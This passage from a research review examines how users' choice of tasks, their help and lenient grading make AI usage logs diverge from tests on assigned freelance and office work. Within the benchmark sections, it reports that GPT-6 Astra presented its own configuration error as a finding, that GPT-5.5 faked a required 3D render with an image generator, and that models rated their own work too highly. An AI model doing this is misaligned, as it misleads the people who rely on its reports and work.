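The sample is far from representative. Only 12% of the linked respondents were women, and roughly 30% worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers. Women handed over whole tasks less often than men, by 7.3 percentage points, even after Anthropic adjusted for occupation. People who delegate less also report lower exposure, so a more balanced sample might well have given lower estimates of exposure. The survey is useful for comparing groups of regular Claude users, but it excludes the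 people whose tasks are most likely to be missing from the logs.

### What people forget, overlook or hide

Surveys depend on memory. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared survey answers from 24 people with chat histories donated by 24 people. The two groups were similar in typical daily use and session length. But short paragraphs were the typical prompt 54 percentage points more often in the survey answers than in the histories, where one-line prompts were far more common. The histories also covered a median of four kinds of task, compared with two in the survey answers, and the differences were largest for coding and translation.

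People easily forget quick requests, so surveys may miss the small tasks that logs capture best. Voncken's thesis can't establish this, because it didn't link people's survey answers to their usage histories, and some of the differences between the two may come from differences between the people themselves.

Workers may also use AI without recognizing it as AI, for example when they accept automatic writing suggestions. This is one reason Bick and colleagues regard their adoption rates as a lower bound. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found a correlation of 0.86 between European workers' reports of using AI and the share of firms using it, across 303 combinations of industry and country. Workers' answers therefore seem to show which industries use AI more, but the correlation could be high even if workers consistently underreport their use.

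Some people hide their use of AI. One respondent to the survey in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026) would "probably be ashamed to admit using the tools", and others feared that colleagues would give them no credit for their work. The survey was small, and the researchers circulated it among their own contacts. Respondents were reluctant to tell colleagues and peers, and people may be franker in an anonymous questionnaire.

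The survey also misses tasks outside its list of ten for each occupation. If payroll reconciliation ranked eleventh among the tasks for a clerk's occupation, Bick and colleagues would not have asked her about it. Their list-based estimates of how common each task is in the economy have a correlation of 0.88 with a measure based on all of O\*NET's tasks. This supports using the lists to estimate how common tasks are, but it doesn't show that they capture how often people use AI for them. Workers might be especially willing to give AI minor tasks, which the lists leave out.

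Online surveys can also miss the people who use AI least. When Zhou and colleagues surveyed 500 Americans on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, fewer than 5% had never used a chat model. According to the Pew Research Center, 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT as of June 2025. Bick and colleagues also recruited online, but they used another company and weighted their sample to match the US population. Their estimate of ChatGPT use was close to the estimate from a survey that selected people by home address and included some without internet access.

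The last difficulty is sample size. Yin and Ogut note that national surveys usually reach too few people in each wave to give reliable rates for detailed occupations. Bick and colleagues combined four waves and published adoption rates for occupations and tasks with at least 20 observations. With 20 observations, an estimate of a 30% adoption rate has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. If one worker in ten used AI for a task, a random sample of 20 would include no users about 12% of the time, giving an estimated adoption rate of zero.

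## Experiments on how people decide what to give an AI

Experiments can test whether people's beliefs about an AI affect which tasks they give it, because researchers control what participants see of the AI before they decide whether to use it. Surveys can record which tasks people do without AI, but they can't show whether those choices would change if people's beliefs did. Experiments can also test whether people choose tasks by what they expect an AI to do well, and whether those expectations are accurate.

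### Judging an AI from a few answers

People judge what an AI can do by generalizing from the answers they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people do this. They define the human generalization function as the probability a person assigns to an AI answering a question correctly after seeing it answer a different one.

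The paper gives an example of how a stronger model can do worse on the tasks people give it. Two models answer all arithmetic questions correctly. The weaker one fails at everything else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user of the weaker model soon learns to ask it only arithmetic questions. A user of the stronger one sees it solve advanced problems and assumes it can do any mathematics. If she asks equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets 67% right, while the weaker model gets 100% of its arithmetic questions right. On a fixed test with that same mix, the stronger model would score 67% and the weaker one 33%. A log could therefore rank the two models in the wrong order even if it recorded every success correctly.

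To measure real generalizations, the researchers asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then showed each person a model's answer to a different question and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, in subjects ranging from law to logical reasoning. When the researchers paired questions at random, most people didn't change their estimates, so they trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would lead to revisions. They collected 18,972 responses. People were more likely to revise after a wrong answer than a right one. By BERT's estimate, the average chance was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

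Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's predictions of people's beliefs to score eight models. If *b* is the belief that the model will answer correctly, and *y* is 1 when it does and 0 when it doesn't, each answer earns

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

A larger α puts more weight on wrong answers and corresponds to a user who relies on the AI only if *b* is at least α/(1 + α). When α is 1, that threshold is 50%, and GPT-4 had the best average score, 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. When α is 99, the threshold is 99%, and GPT-4 had the worst average score, 0.379. Nearly all of the score at α = 99 comes from questions the model got wrong, so people were more confident about GPT-4's mistakes than about those of weaker models.

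However, they were only slightly more confident. The best score at the 99% threshold was 0.392, for a much smaller model called Alpaca. The researchers estimated these scores from 500 sampled pairs of questions. They also inferred people's choices of tasks from predicted beliefs, so nobody in the study chose tasks for an AI. The study is good evidence that people generalize in consistent ways, but weak evidence that stronger models do worse in practice.

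Later experiments let people choose what to give an AI, but used ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4o or scripted answers. They are better evidence of how people form beliefs about AI than of how well those beliefs fit the models of 2026.

### Whether people judge an AI as they would a person

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) used 414 school mathematics problems to test whether people assume that what is hard for humans is also hard for an AI. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems and people solved 67%, but ChatGPT's success had no relation to how hard people found a problem. The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's answers still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard. Their expectations fell about half as steeply with difficulty as those of 222 participants who predicted another person's answers.

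In a second experiment, 117 people made 60 choices between the AI and a human, and learned after each one whether their pick had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easier problems and 23% of the harder ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the AI only the harder problems. When the AI had a name and seemed to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as an impersonal "black box".

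The AI was equally capable in both versions, so the way a company presents its product could change which tasks enter its log. The log's success rate would not show the overuse, because it would be 66% whether people gave the AI only the harder problems or all of them.

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied real use, with a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed 905 current or expecting parents exchanges in which it had misunderstood the question. The answers were all equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might make. A person asked which car seat to buy might explain where to install one, for example, but wouldn't recommend baby food. Among parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Only about 6 people (1.3%) in the first group and 15 (3.3%) in the second went on to use it, so the effect on actual use is much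 less certain.

A newer experiment found little sign that errors on easy tasks discourage people from using an AI tool more than errors on hard tasks do. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors. Some participants saw the errors in the simplest diagrams, and others in the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Errors in simple diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than errors in complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI with odd weaknesses as long as they can tell where the weaknesses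 are, which was fairly easy with ten diagrams in order of difficulty.

The bids also changed less than the results seemed to justify. A fall in the success rate from 90% to 50% makes a chance at $0.50 worth $0.20 less, but bids fell by only $0.06. Participants had to write their own prompts, so they may not have expected to match the success rate they had just seen.

### From belief to use

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) also reports slow learning. In the study, 240 people used a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images, with its accuracy fixed at a different level for each task. People revised their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as probability theory implies they should. If the results justified raising an estimate from 50% to 70%, a typical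 participant would raise it to about 60%. Estimates also carried over between tasks. People who finished one task with an estimate 10 percentage points higher started the next with one 3 to 4 points higher, although the AI's accuracy on the first task was no guide to its accuracy on the second.

These beliefs predicted reliance on the AI better than people's confidence in their own ability did. This supports the idea that users choose what to give an AI based on how likely they think it is to succeed, but participants were deciding whether to accept the AI's answer, not whether to ask for one. A real chat product would log the request even if the user ignored the answer.

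An experiment that partly failed gives better evidence about which tasks people bring to AI. From August 2025, METR (2026) asked 57 software developers to list tasks they planned to do, then decided at random whether they could use AI for each. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had left some tasks off the list because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided listing tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR's sample therefore had too few of the tasks that developers would most want to give an AI, which are also the tasks a usage log would be most likely to contain.

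The developers were clearly sorting tasks by how much they expected AI to help. It is harder to tell whether they were right, because METR couldn't time tasks they didn't submit. In METR's study of early 2025, AI had made experienced developers 19% slower, contrary to expectations. In the later study, METR estimated that AI made returning developers 18% faster, with a margin of error from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR thinks the missing tasks make this an underestimate of the speedup.

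People can also believe that AI would help and still not use it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations between November 2023 and January 2024 for *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*. Among workers who thought ChatGPT could halve the time a task took, about 23% planned to use it for that task in the next two weeks. Of these workers, 36% of those who had used ChatGPT before planned to do so, compared with 3% of those who had not.

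Humlum and Vestergaard also told a randomly chosen group of workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save on their tasks. This changed the workers' beliefs for at least two weeks, but they used ChatGPT no more than the others did. Among workers who expected large savings but didn't plan to use ChatGPT, 42% said they needed training and 36% said their employer restricted it. ChatGPT was about a year old at the time, so these obstacles may have weakened since. But the experiment shows that correcting people's beliefs about how much time AI could save doesn't necessarily lead them to use it more, so tasks it could help with may still be missing from usage logs.

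### Using AI for simple tasks

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found people using AI where it saved almost no time, whereas the Danish workers had left it unused where they thought it would save a lot. The three studies had 2,691 participants and used 24 short tasks, each of which people could do without AI in under five minutes. Half the tasks were easy, such as adding 27 and 56 or writing a one-sentence review of a water bottle, and half were somewhat harder.

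In the first study, 498 people did four tasks each and could ask a chatbot running GPT-4o for help. A separate sample only said whether they would prefer to use AI. In the second study, 600 people predicted how much time and effort the tasks would take, and 1,001 people did them, randomly assigned to work either alone or with AI.

| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done with AI, when people could choose | 33% | 47% |
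| Easy tasks only | 20% | 38% |
| Harder tasks only | 46% | 57% |
| Time without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Effort saved by AI, on a 7-point scale | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The measured saving of 7.5 seconds could be due to chance. On the easy tasks, people with AI took 10 seconds longer than people without it. Participants were good at predicting how long they would need alone, but overlooked how long it takes to use a chatbot. Writing the prompt took an average of 49 seconds and dealing with the answer another 38, even though 41% of the prompts were copied straight from the instructions.

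Yu and colleagues describe much of this use as inefficient, which is fair if the aim is to save time. But people assigned to use AI reported less effort than those working alone (1.74 versus 2.36 on the scale). Some users may be willing to spend a few extra seconds to avoid thinking. In the first study, people who chose AI reported slightly more effort than those who didn't, but they may have found the tasks harder to begin with.

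The third study tested whether using AI once leads to using it again. The researchers had most of the 592 participants do two tasks, either with AI or alone, and then let everyone choose whether to use AI on two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. A control group that had only filled in a questionnaire used AI about as much as those who had started alone, so the difference came from practice with AI. That practice also left people less convinced that working alone was faster.

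Everyone had the same chatbot, so the 17-point gap can't reflect any difference in what the AI could do. The result fits the survey evidence that AI use spreads from one task to another, but the experiment covered only a few minutes, and participants might have kept using the chatbot because it was already open.

The participants were also paid online workers with little at stake. Yu and colleagues counted a single prompt as use, even if the person was only curious or checking an answer. A usage log would count that prompt too, so this is a good measure for judging what ends up in logs.

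Habitual use of this kind can also raise a log's success rate even if the AI has not improved, because it adds easy requests.

### What mistaken beliefs do to a log

Suppose an office has four kinds of task, and each comes up 100 times a month. The AI would succeed at 95% of letters, 85% of meeting summaries, 60% of budgets and 30% of payroll reconciliations, which averages to 67.5% of all tasks. The staff use it for any kind of task they think it would get right at least 75% of the time.

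| Staff's beliefs about the AI's success rates | What they bring | Failures per month | Success rate in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Letters, summaries | 20 out of 200 | 90% |
| 20 points too low | Letters | 5 out of 100 | 95% |
| 20 points too high | Letters, summaries, budgets | 60 out of 300 | 80% |

The log looks best when the staff underestimate the AI. They then give it neither summaries nor payroll, so the log doesn't show that the AI would do one well and the other badly. Staff with accurate beliefs don't give the AI tasks it does badly, so their log also has few failures. Only overconfident staff produce many failures, from which an analyst can learn that the AI is weak at budgets.

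Those failures disappear from later logs once the staff stop asking for budgets, as happened with the clerks who tried payroll and gave up. The staff could be slow to stop, since participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues learned at only half the ideal speed.

Excessive pessimism is harder to correct, since people who never try a task get no results to learn from. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) works out the consequences for a cautious user, who gives the AI a task only if

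estimated error + allowance for uncertainty ≤ the most error she can accept

Suppose a payroll clerk can accept mistakes in 10% of reconciliations. She guesses that the AI would make mistakes in 8%, but adds 7 percentage points for uncertainty because she has never tried it. The total of 15% is above her limit, so she does the work by hand. A new model then cuts the true error rate from 8% to 1%. She has no way of noticing, so her estimate stays at 15% and her payroll work still doesn't appear in the usage log. Gans calls this an abstention trap. He proves that such an improvement has no effect on what people use the AI for until somebody tries a task outside their usual range.

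The proof assumes that people learn only from their own use, and that using AI for one task teaches them nothing about very different ones. The evidence on the second assumption is mixed. For most of the random pairs of questions that Vafa and colleagues tried, people's estimates didn't change, which would keep the clerk in the trap. But participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment carried their beliefs from grammar to travel plans, so a clerk who is pleased with the AI's letters might try it on a payroll. The first assumption could also fail if a colleague told her that the new model is better, though the Danish workers heard this from experts and didn't use ChatGPT any more than before.

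## Tests on tasks that users did not choose

Researchers can give an AI the payroll clerk's reconciliation and have an expert check the result, even if the clerk has never tried this and whether or not she expects the AI to succeed. Researchers choose these assigned tasks or draw them from real work, whereas users decide which tasks appear in a log.

### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects, most of them jobs that freelancers had already done. The researchers started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They dropped 21 that would be hard to test, such as local photography, which requires somebody to be there, and improving a website's search ranking, which takes time to show results. They advertised in the other 43 and recruited 358 freelancers, who sold them samples of past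 work for an average of $41 each. The final set of projects, which passed several rounds of checks and includes some that the researchers commissioned or found online, covers 23 categories.

Each project has a brief, the files needed for the work, and the professional's finished product. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project. An agent received the brief and the files and worked without human help. Three evaluators then compared the agent's work with the professional's, and the majority decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that passed.

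The best of the first six agents, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects, or six. These were mostly small jobs, together worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total. Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but two people who each accepted a random 3% of the work would agree almost as often, 94.2% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The researchers also checked every piece of AI work that the evaluators had passed.

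Scores have since risen quickly. The middle column comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| October 2025 | Mid-2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus: 2.5% | Claude Fable 5: 15.8% | Claude Fable 5.2: 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: 2.1% | Claude Opus 4.8: 8.3% | Claude Opus 5.5: about 21% |
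| GPT-5: 1.7% | GPT-5.5: 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra: about 21% |

Better models account for only part of the rise. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving each agent up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. It had also added a second agent that criticized the first one's work until it approved it or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it cost more to run. Epoch AI, a research group, thought the first round had probably understated what models could do at the time.

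### Which projects the agents could do

In the first round, 45.6% of the agents' work was of poor quality, 35.7% was incomplete and 17.6% included corrupted files. Some work failed in more than one way. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. Others drew a house that looked different from one view to the next.

Some kinds of project went much better than others. The last column of this table is inferred, because the index uses Upwork's categories while most studies of logs use O\*NET's.

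| Kind of project | How agents did | Presence in usage logs |
|---|---|---|
| Reports, data collection, code for interactive charts | Some matched professionals in 2025 | Common |
| Logos and advertisements | Some matched professionals in 2025 | Depends on whether the product makes images |
| Sound effects, mixing, separating vocals from music | Some matched professionals in 2025 | Probably rare |
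| Floor plans and 3D models | Often inaccurate in 2025, better but still flawed in mid-2026 | Probably rare |
| Animation | Smoother by mid-2026, but an example from the best model was still not good enough | Probably rare |

The successes in the 2025 rows total about 25 pieces of work across all six agents, so the pattern is only suggestive. It fits the idea that users bring AI the work it does well. Writing and code are common in logs and were among the agents' strengths, while architecture was among their weaknesses. Explanations, documents and guidance make up much of the log from Anthropic's chat and office products, so floor plans can be only a limited share of it.

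A barrier could produce the same pattern. An architect whose AI product can't open her design files has no reason to ask it for a floor plan, even if the model is good at architecture. But some agents matched professionals at audio work, so if few people ask a chatbot to separate the vocals from a song, the most likely reason is that they haven't thought of it or that their product doesn't accept sound files.

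In Claude's logs, the success rate stayed flat as tasks got longer, which could have come from users' choices, their help or a lenient judge. On the index, nobody chose tasks for the AI or helped with them, and people judged the results. The Center for AI Safety still found that success didn't fall with the time a professional had needed, and if anything rose slightly. The agents couldn't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A flat success rate in a log that covers many kinds of work is therefore weak evidence that users selected tasks the AI could do. The evidence from the index is also limited, because models that passed between 6% and 16% of projects had little room to do worse on the long ones.

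### One organization's work

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. The project grew out of an exercise in which one of its researchers gave AI agents some of his regular tasks, and they failed all of them. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of studies (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

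On November 17, a second report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard for Epoch's employees on any task. But two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. Graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

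A model can average 82% and never pass, because the grade is the share of requirements its work met, while passing means meeting all of them, as an employee must. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an 82% chance of meeting each one independently, it would meet all ten only about 14% of the time. Real requirements also differ in difficulty, and the same hard ones may make every attempt fail.

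In an October example from *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Most of the experiment might have been sound, but the conclusion would have misled anyone who relied on it. In the November round, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings.

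These are failures of judgment on open-ended work, and poor prompting does not explain them. A judge that read only a chat transcript could easily miss them.

The test is small, however. A model that would meet the standard on 24% of such tasks would still have a 5% chance of failing all 11 in a set like October's. The result rules out a model that could do most of Epoch's work unaided, but not one that could do a tenth of it.

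### New users with set tasks

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, tested agents with human users but chose the tasks for them. Their 31 participants often used chatbots but had never used an agent. Each did two tasks using Manus or OpenAI's Operator, with 20 minutes per task. The three possible tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and working out how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

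Participants generally finished their tasks and liked the agents. On a usability scale that runs from 0 to 100, average ratings ranged from 70 for making slides with Operator to 91 for making them with Manus. The researchers had checked beforehand that the tasks were simple and doable, so this success says little about harder work. The study is more useful for what went wrong, since the researchers could watch people's screens and hear what they were thinking. The problems had several sources:

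- **The AI.** Manus recommended courses that didn't exist. Operator kept trying to use slide-making websites that it couldn't control.
- **The surroundings.** Some websites took Operator for a malicious program and blocked it. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into a block or some other technical error.
- **The use.** When Operator asked a participant to take over and sign in to Google Slides, one thought it wanted him or her to make the slides and complained that it was "throwing the job back at me." Others typed only the first step of a job, expecting to continue from there, and the agent treated that step as the whole job.

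Some of these would be hard to tell apart in a log. If a user wanted a whole slide deck but asked only for the first step, the log would show a success once the agent completed that step. When Operator froze, it usually gave no error message, and several participants blamed themselves or their computers. An analyst would see only that the conversation had stopped.

The interviews also suggest why people might not bring these tasks to an agent outside a study. One participant didn't fully trust the agent and wanted to plan a trip by hand first to compare the results. Another didn't want to share a Google password. Both had just seen that an agent could plan a holiday, so if their next holiday doesn't appear in a log, caution is a more likely reason than the agent's lack of ability.

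Agents have improved since then. OpenAI has merged Operator into a newer product and reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. That should mean fewer frozen screens and less waiting. The critic that the Center for AI Safety added to its agents addresses another complaint, that agents don't notice when their work is bad. Neither change stops websites from blocking automated visitors or makes people willing to share a password. More capable agents may need less careful instructions, but users still have to know what to ask for.

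### How these tasks were selected

Users didn't choose any of these tasks, but somebody did, and each choice could raise or lower the scores.

Mazeika and colleagues left back-end development, the programming behind a website that visitors don't see, out of the Remote Labor Index because evaluators couldn't easily inspect it in a browser. AI is good at programming, so this probably lowered the scores. They also left out tutoring, which requires contact with a client, and project management, which requires a team. These would probably have been harder for agents than a self-contained brief, so excluding them probably raised the scores. Epoch AI describes the remaining projects as multimedia work, and argues that even high scores would mean only that people in digital professions spent more of their time delegating to AI, not that AI could take over those professions entirely.

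Every project also comes with a professional's finished work, so the sample excludes jobs that the freelancer abandoned or that turned out to be impossible. It also excludes work that freelancers weren't free to share. Confidentiality keeps some tasks out of usage logs too, so payroll records, for example, could easily be missing from both the sample and the logs.

A firm has most reason to hire a freelancer for work its own staff can't do, such as animating an advertisement, and is unlikely to post a job for tidying up a spreadsheet. The index may therefore include too little of the routine work that fills an office day, and AI may do that work well.

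Epoch's tasks come from one research organization. Hong and colleagues explain that Epoch dropped the task of making a basic chart from the test, and partly automated it in daily work, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one at the first try. Removing such tasks is a sensible way to keep a test difficult, but it means that "No model met the standard on any task" describes only the tasks left after Epoch removed at least one success. People tend to give AI a task once it can do it, so the same improvement in a model can add a task to usage logs and remove it from Epoch's test.

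Shome and colleagues made the opposite choice when they picked tasks they knew the agents could do.

### Why the gap is more than selection

Anthropic's logs show a 67% success rate for Claude.ai conversations, most of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled. The same model passed only 2.1% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. Users' choice of tasks that suited the model explains at most part of this 65-point difference.

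First, the standards were very different. Claude judged whether a conversation had achieved what the user wanted, while the evaluators asked whether a client would accept the work as equal to a professional's. A rough floor plan might satisfy someone deciding where to put a sofa but would fail on the index.

The graders differed too. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI agent that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. It adjusted this judge until its pass rate matched the human one on older models, then used it on newer ones:

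| Model | Pass rate, human evaluators | Pass rate, AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

If the judge passed every real success, it must also have passed about one failure in eight. GPT-5.5 had faked one picture of a bathroom with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model. The judge of Claude's logs is given only the transcript. Hong also found that models rated their own output above better human work, which is another reason to be wary when a model grades itself. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so the problem is mainly that its scores are too high.

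Users also help the AI with the tasks they bring, whereas the agents on the index worked alone.

These differences could produce a large gap without any selection. Suppose that an AI working alone matches a professional on 30% of tasks, and that users bring it a random sample of their work. Their corrections raise the rate to 45%. Another 15% of the results are worse than a professional's but good enough for the user, which brings the success rate to 60%. If the judge also passes a fifth of the remaining failures, the rate in the log will be 68%. The rate on a test of assigned tasks would be 30%, and an analyst comparing the two might wrongly conclude that users had avoided the hard tasks.

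### A design that isolates selection

To measure selection, researchers would have to change which tasks the AI gets and keep everything else the same. They could do it with a few hundred office workers over a month:

1. Workers list each task as it comes up and save the files it needs. They use AI or not, as they normally would, and note which.
2. Researchers draw 300 tasks at random from those that workers gave to an AI, and another 300 from the whole list.
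3. The worker who had each task writes a brief for it.
4. One fixed version of a model attempts all 600, with the same software and budget and no human help.
5. Experts grade the results against one standard, without knowing which sample a task came from.

The difference between the two success rates is the effect of selection for an AI working alone. If the rates were 55% for chosen tasks and 40% for the random sample, the 15-point difference would have a margin of error of about 8 points. Testing 600 tasks would therefore be enough to detect the effect but not to measure it precisely.

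Workers must decide whether to give a task to an AI before they write the brief. Explaining a task is part of the effort of handing it over, so workers who had already written the brief might hand over more than usual. They must also remain free to use AI on everything they list. The developers in METR's study left tasks off their lists because they might have had to do them without AI.

Two more rounds of grading would connect the result to the log. Experts would grade the original conversations about the chosen tasks, and so would the AI judge that the company normally uses. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

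| Tasks | Human help | Grader | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by users | Yes | AI judge | 80% |
| Chosen by users | Yes | Experts | 68% |
| Chosen by users | No | Experts | 55% |
| Random sample | No | Experts | 40% |

The grader accounts for 12 points of the 40-point gap, human help for 13 and selection for 15. To isolate the effect of human help, the original conversations would have to use the same model and software as the later attempts.

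The size of the selection effect can depend on whether people help the AI. Suppose workers also helped with the random sample, and this raised the AI's success rate from 40% to 60%, because help matters more on difficult tasks. Selection would then account for only 8 points, the difference between 68% and 60%. A firm that wants to automate work without supervision needs the 15-point figure, and a firm that wants to give its staff an assistant needs the 8-point figure.

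Some firms would refuse to share their files, so confidential tasks would again be missing. Researchers could recover some of them by running the model on the firms' own computers, and could calculate worst-case bounds for the rest.

The random sample also includes tasks that workers did not give to the AI. If workers gave it 30% of their tasks, and it succeeded at 55% of those and 40% of the whole sample, it would succeed at about 34% of the rest. Researchers could ask workers why they did those tasks themselves. If the AI got a payroll reconciliation right, a clerk might answer that her employer doesn't allow AI for that work, or that she had never thought of using it. If the AI got the figures wrong, she may have had good reason to do the work herself, even if the reason she gave was her employer's rule.
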